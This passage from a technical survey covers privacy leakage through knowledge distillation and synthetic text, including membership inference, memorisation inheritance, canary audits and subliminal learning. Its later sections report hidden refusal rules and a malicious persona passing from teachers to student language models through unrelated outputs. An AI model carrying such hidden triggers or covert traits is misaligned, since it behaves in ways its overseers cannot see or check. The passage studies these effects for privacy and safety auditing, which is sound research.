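Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, ran similar tests on models that generate text. They took 11,000 pairs of instructions and answers from Dolly, a public collection written by employees of the company Databricks, and divided them equally into a private set for the teacher and a public set for the students. The teachers were GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and the students had between about 0.1 and 3 billion. The researchers compared six distillation methods:

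| Method | Answers the student trains on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| KD | Public set | KL divergence |
| SeqKD | Written by the teacher | KL divergence |
| ImitKD | Written by the student | KL divergence |
| GKD | Public set | Mix of KL and reverse KL |
| MiniLLM | Public set and student | Reverse KL |
| DistiLLM | Public set and student, in varying shares | Modified reverse KL |

They measured each membership test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the private set scores higher than one that neither model trained on. Both kinds of record came from the same random split of Dolly, so a student that had inherited nothing should give an AUC of about 0.5. The best of seven tests had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the teachers, which had evidently fitted their private data very closely. On the students, the best test's AUC ranged from 0.64 for GKD to 0.83 for ImitKD.

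An attacker who needs to be nearly certain would get much less from these students. When the attacks wrongly flagged 5% of other records, they detected on average only 6.8% of the private records through the GPT-2 students and 7.9% through the OPT students, while the best attack on the GPT-2 teacher itself detected 97%. These results look more reassuring than those of Jagielski and colleagues, but the attacks were weaker. None of them used students distilled with and without each record as a baseline, so they could easily have missed the few records that distillation protects least.

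The loss made a clear difference. Ordinary KL divergence penalises the student heavily for giving almost no probability to a token that the teacher finds plausible. Reverse KL exchanges the two models,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q_v\,(\log q_v - \log p_v),$$

and penalises the student mainly for favouring tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the student gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The ordinary loss is about 0.15 nats and the reverse loss about 0.08, so reverse KL puts less pressure on the student to copy the smaller probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary KL gave the highest AUCs, 0.76 for a GPT-2 student and 0.74 for an OPT student, and reverse KL gave the lowest for both.

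Training on text that the student wrote had the opposite effect. As the share of this text rose from 0% to 100%, the AUC increased from 0.69 to 0.76 for the GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for the OPT student. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student's answers may include some private data, and that training on them reinforces it. MiniLLM and DistiLLM use both reverse KL and student-written text, so the two effects probably partly offset each other. Smaller students also leaked less, with an average AUC of 0.58 for the smallest GPT-2 student and 0.61 for the largest, but they were worse at following instructions.

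The paper also states that students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorises. It measures memorisation by counting how many of 32 tokens each model can reproduce, and 11.35% is the share of samples for which the teacher and student reproduce the same number. A sample could count even if both models reproduced only a few tokens, so the figure doesn't mean that students recited 11.35% of the texts in full.

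The membership test worked worst on the tasks where students copied most, which were classification and questions about a supplied passage. Its AUC was below 0.60 on those tasks and close to 0.90 on creative writing and general questions, where it worked best. A hospital would therefore need to test a student for both membership and copying, even if the first test found it safe.

### Results on newer models

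In all three studies, the teachers had fitted their data closely, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Evidence from newer models is mixed, and much of it comes from work on a different problem. Developers worry that a teacher has seen a public test's questions and will pass the answers on to its students. This is similar to held-out recall, but with real questions instead of random labels.

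In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teachers on the answers to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, then distilled students on questions from medical exams. A tiny student based on BERT, an older language model, scored 74% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Llama students with one and three billion weights scored 36% and 39%. Some of the Llama students' scores may reflect their own ability, because the main comparison doesn't include the same models distilled from a teacher that hadn't been trained on the answers.

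In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) found that such gains were small across eight classification benchmarks, and statistically significant in only two cases. They conclude that distillation mostly removes test answers. The gains grew when they made the test questions less like the training ones, which fits the results with random labels. Memorised answers help a model more when it can't work them out from other data. In hospital records, a surprising diagnosis would therefore be more exposed than a predictable one.

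Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They used soft labels to distill a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion weights on ordinary Dolly instructions. The student scored 29.8% on GPQA when its teacher had trained on the questions and 25.8% when its teacher hadn't. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference is eight answers and could easily be chance.

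The same study found a much larger effect for a hidden rule. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any request containing certain common words. Students trained on these teachers' soft labels for ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of requests containing those words, depending on the model. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3%. Soft labels can therefore transmit a rule that the teacher's text doesn't show. But the teachers had learned the rule from a whole dataset, so one patient's note would leave a far weaker signal.

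Comparisons of published models are harder to interpret. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) tested 12 teacher-student pairs and found that attacks were about equally accurate on both, although the students protected the training data less well. They assume that the student's training data include the teacher's, and their comparison texts date from after the models' release. The attacks could therefore be detecting data that the student was trained on directly, or the age of the text.

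The strongest result on recent models comes from *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026), which studied on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The teacher also receives a reference answer that is hidden from the student, which in a hospital could be a clinician's confidential annotation of a case. The researchers tested 15 students with up to four billion weights on mathematics, medicine and programming.

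To test for a record, their attack has the student write new text about it, then compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from eight reference models trained without the record. The attack's AUC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack on each student. When the researchers applied older attacks to the same generated text, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from using the student's generated text instead of its probabilities for the reference answer. For one medical student, the attack detected 74% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training set. A version that used the student's text but not its probabilities still reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

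Lu and colleagues' attacker already has the case and the reference answer, and learns only whether the developer used them. The student also trained on the case description, and the teacher received the answer as input during distillation instead of learning it in earlier training. The result therefore applies directly to a hospital that gives its teacher the patient's note while training the student. It is weaker evidence about the smaller model in the clinics, whose teacher had only the trace of the note in its weights.

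## How much memorised text passes from teacher to student

A student model can carry detectable traces of the patient's note without being able to reproduce any of its text. The patient may worry more about recitation, where someone types the opening of the note into the clinics' model and the model completes it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that students reproduce less than half as much of their training text as ordinary models of the same size.

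### Rates of exact recall

The researchers fine-tuned the teacher, an open model with 12 billion weights called Pythia 12B, on a million 256-token passages from web pages. They then used the same passages to train students and baselines, all starting from the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The students learned to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 2, while the baselines learned from the text itself with the ordinary next-token loss. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produced the following 50 exactly.

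The researchers repeated the experiment with other text and with two other model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. The OLMo-2 teacher had 7 billion weights and its student had 1 billion, while the Qwen-3 teacher had 8 billion and its student had 1.7 billion.

| Models and text | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
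| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| OLMo-2, web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The result also held under two other definitions of memorisation. When the researchers counted close but imperfect copies, they found 1,104 for the Pythia baseline and 502 for the student. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a continuation of 100, the counts were 630 and 316. The students also predicted held-out text better than the baselines did. The OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 students closed 78% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between baseline and teacher, although the main Pythia student closed only 19%.

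An early test on pre-training had a similar result. A student with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 0.06% of about a million passages after training on them five times. The released Pythia model of the same size, which had trained on them once, reproduced 0.27%.

Even a rate of 0.07% could affect many people in a large archive. If it held for the 378,035 clinical notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used, a student could reproduce about 270 of them.

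### Passages that only the teacher had memorised

The main Pythia students memorised 706 passages, counting any that at least one of three training runs produced. The teacher and the baselines had both memorised 676 of these. They were mostly repetitive passages that a file-compression program could shrink a lot, and a model of this size tends to memorise such passages with or without a teacher.

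Borkar and colleagues measured inheritance using the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baselines had not. The students recited 18 of them, or 0.9%, though the paper's introduction gives the inherited share as 2%. Inheritance was more noticeable in the other families, where passages memorised by the teacher but not the baseline made up 13% of what the OLMo-2 student recited and 27% of what the Qwen-3 student recited. For Qwen-3, that was about 700 passages, only 2% to 3% of those that its teacher had memorised and its baseline had not.

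Hard distillation passed on more memorised text than soft distillation. The researchers gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it generate the next 206, and trained another student on the results with the ordinary loss. This student's overall rate was again 0.07%, but it recited 50 of the 1,955 passages, almost three times as many as the soft-distilled students.

The teacher's prompts help to explain the difference. They were the same 50 tokens as in the memorisation test, so the student's training text included the true continuation of each of the 3,327 passages that the teacher could recite. The student recited 723 of those passages, or 22%. A hospital would create the same exposure by prompting its teacher with the openings of real notes. If it left the patient's note out of the prompts, the teacher would be much less likely to write the note's continuation.

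The soft-distillation result has a serious limitation for deletion requests because the students trained on the same passages as the teacher. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the teacher's probabilities from the effect of reading the passages directly. Some of the 18 inherited passages may also be coincidences, since the students memorised 12 passages that the teacher had not. Isolating the teacher's contribution would require students that had not trained on the teacher's passages. Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher's and students' data apart, but their figure of 11.35% is not a rate of full recitation.

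### Why students copy less

With the ordinary loss, training pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 1, even if nobody could have predicted that token, such as a patient's surname. With soft labels, training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's instead. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 0, the target for the most likely token is 0.67 at temperature 2, so training doesn't push the student's probability for that token above 0.67.

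Borkar and colleagues looked for this effect in 696 passages that the teacher and the baselines had memorised but the students had not. For each passage, they measured the probability each model gave the true continuation and the entropy of its predictions. The teacher gave the continuations high probability with low entropy, so the passages were easy for it. The baseline also gave them high probability, but with much higher entropy. The researchers call this "forced memorization", because the loss had pushed a small model to fit text that it couldn't predict well. The student's entropy was about as high as the baseline's, but it gave the true continuations low probability. On this account, soft labels let a small model remain uncertain where it can't match its teacher.

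The account is plausible, but the measurements don't prove it, because a model that fails to recite a passage will nearly always give it a lower probability, whatever the reason. The hard-distilled student's result is also difficult to explain this way. That student trained with the ordinary loss on the true continuations of the 1,372 passages that both the teacher and the baselines had memorised, yet it recited only 673 of them. Soft labels can't explain any of this difference, though part of it may arise because the baselines' total pools three training runs.

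Because students mostly memorise easy passages, a developer can predict which ones they will memorise. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two numbers available before distillation, the teacher's perplexity on a passage and the passage's compressed size. In tests with three ordinary passages for every memorised one, the classifier flagged every memorised passage, and 99.4% of its flags were correct. Memorised passages are much rarer in the full dataset, about one in 1,400. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 2,000 ordinary passages along with the 706 memorised ones. A developer could remove them all and lose only about 0.3% of the million passages.

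The classifier needs examples of what a student has memorised, so someone has to train and test at least one student first. Results from another model family may not help, because the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models had no memorised passages in common even though they trained on the same data.

The passages that students recite are also very different from the records that membership tests expose most. Students recite text that compresses well, such as a discharge template, whereas the most exposed records contain details that are hard to compress, such as an unusual surname next to a rare diagnosis.

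### Translation and question answering

Distillation increased memorisation in the translation models studied in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025). The teachers trained on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in five language directions. The students trained on the same source sentences paired with the teachers' translations, and baselines of the same size trained on the original translations.

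The students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baselines did. Many exact matches are simply correct translations, so the researchers also counted cases where a model produced the full original translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. One model wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" when the Polish words for football were missing from its input. As a share of exact matches, such cases were 57% more common in students than in baselines, but less common than in teachers.

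The students had received only the 18.4% of original translations that the teacher reproduced word for word. Borkar and colleagues' hard-distilled student received the true continuation of only 0.33% of its passages, and this difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results. A source sentence limits what a translator can write, so a teacher often arrives at the original translation, whereas the first 50 tokens of a web page allow far more continuations. A hospital that used its model to turn structured records into standard letters would be closer to the translation case.

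Two of Dankers and Raunak's findings are more reassuring for the patient. Students did not copy more of the examples that scored high on Feldman's measure, which are those whose presence in the training data made the most difference to the teacher. They also copied very little where the teacher had been unsure of its translation. But in 59% of the cases where students memorised text, the teacher had written that text, so a search for copies of the original data could miss it.

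Before the teacher generated the students' training data, the researchers briefly fine-tuned it on sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. This reduced memorisation from partial sentences by 24% on average, but the effect varied greatly between languages.

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) tested question answering with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher trained on 10,000 instructions and answers from Dolly, and smaller students trained on the same instructions. Singh measured how often each model reproduced the original answer exactly. The teacher did so for 65.4% of the examples.

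| Training method | 760 million weights | 360 million | 120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% |
| Soft labels | 47.2% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Teacher's text | 31.5% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Reverse KL | 9.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |

The rates are much higher than for web text, probably in part because some answers are short and a model can find them in a passage supplied with the question. Distillation reduced copying in every case, but only slightly for the largest student trained on soft labels, which also copied more than the one trained on the teacher's text. Borkar and colleagues found the opposite, that hard distillation passes on more. Singh used one dataset, so it is hard to know how far the difference would carry over to clinical notes.

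Counting only exact matches can also understate copying. Singh's smallest student trained on the teacher's text reproduced far fewer answers exactly than the ordinary model of the same size, but its answers shared more words with the originals (an overlap score of 0.75, against 0.67 for the ordinary model). A paraphrase that includes a patient's diagnosis would harm the patient as much as an exact copy.

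### Why temperature has opposite effects

Borkar and colleagues found that student models reproduced less memorised text when the distillation temperature was higher. Jagielski and colleagues had found that a higher temperature made the teacher's training records easier to detect. The results are compatible because the two tests depend on different parts of the teacher's probabilities.

To recite a 50-token passage, the student has to rank the right token first at every position. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each position, independently of the others, it has a 61% chance of reciting the whole passage. At 95% per position, that chance falls to 8%. Low temperatures put nearly all the weight on the teacher's top token, which trains the student to rank that token first.

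A membership test can use much smaller differences. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0 without the patient's note, and training on the note raises the logit of the last one, "HIV", to 0.5. The table shows the top token's target without the note and how much the note adds to the target for "HIV".

| Temperature | Target for the top token | Increase for "HIV" due to the note |
|---|---|---|
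| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 doubles the trace of the note in the student's targets but makes the push towards the top token much weaker. At a temperature of 100, the trace has almost gone. Behrens and Zdeborová similarly describe temperature as a setting that moves training from recovering the teacher's top answers to fitting its whole function.

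The experiments also differ in what the students were trained on, which may matter. Borkar and colleagues tested students on passages from the students' own training data, whereas Jagielski and colleagues' students were not trained on the teacher's records. Neither group ran both tests on the same students, so a hospital that lowers the temperature to hide who was in its data would still need to check whether the student now reproduces more of its own training text.

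### What removal does to other records

Borkar and colleagues also removed the 706 memorised passages from the students' data and distilled again from the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. The number of memorised passages fell from 706 to four, and all four were new. This comes close to the patient's situation, where the teacher has seen a record and the student has not. The paper doesn't specify whether the count includes the removed passages. If it does, the students memorised none of them through the teacher's predictions on other text.

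Four new passages could easily be normal variation between training runs, but other experiments show that removing some records can expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used the LiRA attack to find the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 training photographs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one photograph in 10,000, the attack detected 1.5% of the full set. After the researchers removed the 5,000 and retrained, it detected 0.6% of the remaining 45,000, compared with the 0.1% expected if their exposure had stayed the same. Removing 5,000 random photographs had almost no effect on the detection rate, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The researchers suggest that once the most unusual photographs were gone, some that had seemed ordinary became the new outliers.

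Removing memorised personal details from a language model's training data can also cause the retrained model to reveal others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on that text. They collected the addresses that the model produced in response to 25,000 prompts, removed them from the data and trained again from the same starting model. The new model produced addresses that the first one had not, and the same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Both kinds of removal exposed more new addresses than retraining on unchanged data did. The first model had assigned unusually high probability to the newly exposed addresses, so it was probably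 already close to producing them.

Membership tests give further evidence, though mostly from image classifiers. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) retrained a classifier without the forget set. A standard attack then recognised 91% of the retained photographs as training data, up from 80%. That figure counts only correct detections, so it would also rise if the attack flagged more photographs of every kind. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) warns that people who request a deletion can exploit it by comparing the model's answers before and after to identify other people's records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a test of two recent approximate unlearning methods, in which leakage also increased for more than half of the remaining records.

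Deleting one patient's note would change much less than removing a tenth of the data, but a hospital processes many deletion requests over time, and patients with unusual conditions may be the most likely to make them. After each batch, the hospital would need to retest the remaining notes in both the teacher and the student. Adding noise during training may offer more lasting protection. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* describes a defence that adds noise and gives the most exposed records less weight. On one benchmark, it reduced the risk for both those records and the others, with no obvious sign that risk had shifted between them.

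## What synthetic training text carries from the model that wrote it

The hospital group might also have its first model write invented clinical notes, to share with researchers or to train other models. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example, a hospital that releases synthetic records so that outsiders can study treatment outcomes. Other organisations can store, filter, resell and train on the invented notes for years without access to the model that wrote them, even after the group has unlearned the patient's note in that model.

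Synthetic text can show that a record was in the training data without repeating any long passage from it. The group can search the synthetic notes for the patient's name more easily than it could search a model's weights, but finding nothing doesn't establish that the notes are safe to release.

### Detecting a planted record from text alone

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Canary's Echo* with planted records called canaries. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, and separately on 120,000 news articles. For each dataset they prepared 1,000 canaries and included about half of them, chosen at random, 12 times each. Each fine-tuned model then wrote as many texts as it had trained on, from short prompts that named only a sentiment or a news category. The attacker saw these texts but had no access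 to the model.

The most successful attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. If $C(a,b)$ is the number of times that word $b$ follows word $a$ in the synthetic text, $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ appears, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the attacker estimates

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

and multiplies these probabilities along the canary. Some canaries score highly only because they consist of common words. To correct for this, the attacker divides the result by the average score from four reference models' synthetic text. Two of these models trained on the canary and two did not.

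The table compares this attack with one that could query the model itself. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Planted records | Attack on the model | Attack on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Real review excerpts | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Unusual generated text, among reviews | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Real news articles | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Unusual generated text, among news | 0.996 | 0.65 |

The attack on the text is much weaker than the attack on the model, but it does better than guessing in every row. For real review excerpts, the gap was small at a low false positive rate, where it matters most. When both attacks wrongly flagged 1% of the other canaries, the attack on the model detected 15% of the planted excerpts and the attack on the text detected 10%.

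As with a distilled student, no attack on the text can beat the best attack on the model. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary has to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as it is through the model. They also assume an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows all the training data except which canaries it included. The need for repetition protects the patient's record less than it may seem to, since the same passages often recur across a patient's notes.

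A search for copied passages would have missed most of the evidence. In one test with 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word sequences from a canary hardly ever appeared in either case. Even for the canary that the attack identified with the most confidence, the longest copied string was 52 characters, out of 296 in the whole canary.

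### Why odd records are hard to find in the text

As Meeus and colleagues made canaries less predictable, the attack on the model got steadily better at detecting them. The attack on the model's synthetic text also improved at first, but it fell to the level of guessing for the most unusual canaries.

A record can influence synthetic text only if the model has learned it and also writes something similar when prompted. Training on a canary made of improbable words strongly affects the model, but a prompt for a film review almost never leads it to begin that string. If the model had a one in a million chance of starting a review with the canary's opening words, it would probably never do so in 43,000 reviews, however well it had learned the rest. If the opening were a common phrase with a chance of one in a thousand, about 43 reviews would start that way, and some might continue with words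 from the canary.

Meeus and colleagues therefore built canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. On film reviews, with overall predictability held constant, the AUC was 0.67 for entirely generated canaries, 0.76 for those that began with 30 ordinary words, and 0.74 for entirely real excerpts. On news articles, a mixed canary also gave the best result, but the AUC rose and fell irregularly as the opening got longer.

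Many clinical notes begin with a standard phrase such as "patient presents with" and go on to details that few other notes contain. A patient whose note looks ordinary until it ends in a rare diagnosis may be more exposed through synthetic text than one whose whole note is unusual.

### Training a second model on the text

Word pairs can't capture every change that a training record makes to a model's writing. The record might make a topic slightly more common, or make certain words more likely to appear several sentences apart. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects by training a second language model on the synthetic text. This training combines many faint signals that are too sparse to see in any one sample.

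They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 planted emails among them. The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 new emails. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma model on those emails and scored each planted email $c$ by

$$s(c) = \log P_{\text{second}}(c) - \log P_{\text{original}}(c).$$

If the planted emails score higher than 3,000 similar emails that the first model never saw, the synthetic text carries information about the planted ones. The table shows how many planted emails each method detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones.

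| Planted emails | Copies of each | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The second model was far better at finding emails that appeared ten times, though the researchers ran the word-pair attack without reference models, which weakens it. Emails generated at temperature 2 often start normally and then turn into nonsense, so their success fits Meeus and colleagues' results for mixed canaries. When emails appeared three times, the second model detected few more than guessing would. The comparison doesn't include emails that appeared only once.

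The second model is also an ordinary product of hard distillation from the first. An organisation that bought the hospital's synthetic notes and trained a model on them would be doing the same thing as the auditor, so the experiment measures what such a model inherits as well as what an attacker could discover. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect with soft labels, where records were easier to detect in the trained student models than in the labels used to train them.

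The experiment's design probably increased the leak, because all the planted emails had the same placeholder as their subject line and together made up 6.4% of the training data. A model that reproduced this proportion would start about 6,400 of its 100,000 emails with the placeholder, giving the planted text many more chances to reappear than a single patient's note would have. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that releasing only the text gives considerably more protection than releasing the model, but they warn against assuming that the text is safe.

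### Real disclosures and coincidences

If the hospital searches its synthetic notes and finds the patient's phone number, the model may have learned it from the patient's records or produced it by chance. Amin and colleagues call a match a "phantom disclosure" if it would have occurred even if the model had not trained on the patient's records. Their 2026 framework estimates the number of phantom disclosures without planted records or access to the model.

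The data owner flips a coin for each person, trains the generator only on data from those who come up heads, and holds out the rest. An auditor then searches the synthetic text for rare details from both groups, such as a phone number belonging to only one person. This training cannot have caused a match with someone in the held-out group, although the original model may have seen that person's details elsewhere.

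In a test with fictitious financial documents, a fine-tuned model's text contained 763 unique personal details from the dataset. Of these, 492 belonged to people in the training group and 271 to people in the held-out group. The groups were about equal in size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches were probably coincidences too. Training would then explain the other 221 or so, about 29% of the total.

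To decide whether such an excess could be chance, the framework compares the number of training matches with a threshold. With $m$ matches in total, $d_i$ of them belonging to person $i$, and an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\frac{m}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\sum_i d_i^2\Bigr)\log\frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

If all 763 matches belonged to different people, 492 would be clearly above the threshold of about 415 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The threshold rises when a few people account for many matches, because a single coin flip then moves all of a person's matches together. When the researchers trained the generator with added noise, a protection covered in a later section, they found 15 matches in the training group and 11 in the held-out group, which is consistent with chance.

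Amin and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of asking a language model to rewrite each real record without personal details or copied sentences. On a collection of postings, 116 of the 121 personal details that survived came from the training group. They then compared records by meaning instead of exact wording, using only the records least like the others in the dataset. This distinguished rewritten records from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.93 on newspaper comments and 0.86 on tweets. The same comparison did little better than guessing on text from fine-tuned models, probably because a fine-tuned model writes from what it learned about many records, while a rewriting model is given the whole record.

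Rewritten notes may still be easier to deal with after a deletion request. If the hospital keeps a list of which rewrite came from which note, it can delete the patient's rewrites along with the originals. It can't make such a list for notes generated by a fine-tuned model, because each one reflects the whole training set to some extent.

The framework can't settle an individual request because it measures an excess across many people. It also needs a held-out group chosen before training, which the hospital won't have if it trained on every patient.

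### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Synthetic text can also transmit a model's general tendencies, even when the text is about something unrelated. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in *Nature* in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on them. The instruction about owls was not in the student's training data, but the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

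*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models. The table shows how often students named each animal before and after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred that animal.

| Animal | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
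| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The effect is large in some cases and absent in others. It also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points for the owl result in Qwen. More worrying traits can pass in the same way. Number sequences from a teacher with a malicious persona raised the rate of malicious answers in a Qwen student from zero to 29.5%, but barely affected a Llama student.

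An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), also found strong but uneven effects. It tested preferences for animals, actors and politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

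The result depends on how the developer trains and tests the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest in adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also usually required the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the prompt from its training and in 12.9% when given no prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Nature Asia notes in its summary of the original paper that the traits Cloud and colleagues chose were very simple.

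When a trait does pass to a student model, it can persist through several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of students, each on the output of the one before, and found that the trait faded slowly once it had reached the first student.

### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student that imitates a teacher on any text moves towards the teacher's traits under certain conditions, mainly that both models start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the core of the proof as a result about a single training step.

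Say the teacher acquires a trait by taking a small gradient step that changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on the student's training texts with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs on those texts then change by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

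$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T.$$

Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change left its outputs on these texts unchanged. Since $\Delta_T$ was the direction that reduced the loss for the trait, the student's step also reduces that loss, to a first approximation, whatever the texts are about.

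A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix of derivatives, $J'$, so its step is not of the form $J^{\top}J\Delta_T$ and may point in any direction relative to the teacher's change. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a teacher's preference alters the numbers the teacher generates in an essentially arbitrary way, and that only a model with the same internal structure can recover the preference from them.

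Experiments across different models support this. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on number sequences from teachers of each kind, choosing the sequences that the student associated most strongly with the trait. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student named the owl in 10.4% of answers for Qwen, 6.8% for Llama and 29.3% for Gemma. In the six combinations of different models, the rate was between 0.8% and 2.1%.

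*Quantum Subliminal Learning* explains that, even for identical starting points, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the same direction over many steps, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found evidence that the alignment can last beyond the first step, though its experiment used handwritten digits.

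On this account, the hospital's models most likely to inherit the first model's influence would be copies of that model, or of its base model, that developers fine-tune on text the first model wrote. The smaller model in the clinics has a different number of weights, so it can't share the teacher's starting point in this sense. In Ding and colleagues' federated simulation, more wrong answers likewise survived in students that shared the teacher's base model.

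### How slight preferences add up

Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism that links the teacher's individual outputs to the student's behaviour. For each response $r$ to a prompt $x$, they measure how much more probable it is under the instruction to prefer owls than under neutral instructions:

$$G(x,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl}, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid \text{neutral}_k, x).$$

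If the teacher writes its responses under the owl instruction, the average of $G$ is a sum of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. A single response may have a negative $G$, but the collection as a whole favors the trait.

If the instruction changes the teacher's choice between two numbers from 50:50 to 55:45, the gap is 0.095 nats for the favored number and −0.105 for the other. The average is only 0.005 nats when weighted by the new probabilities. If every choice had the same bias, the total over 10,000 sequences of ten numbers would be about 500 nats.

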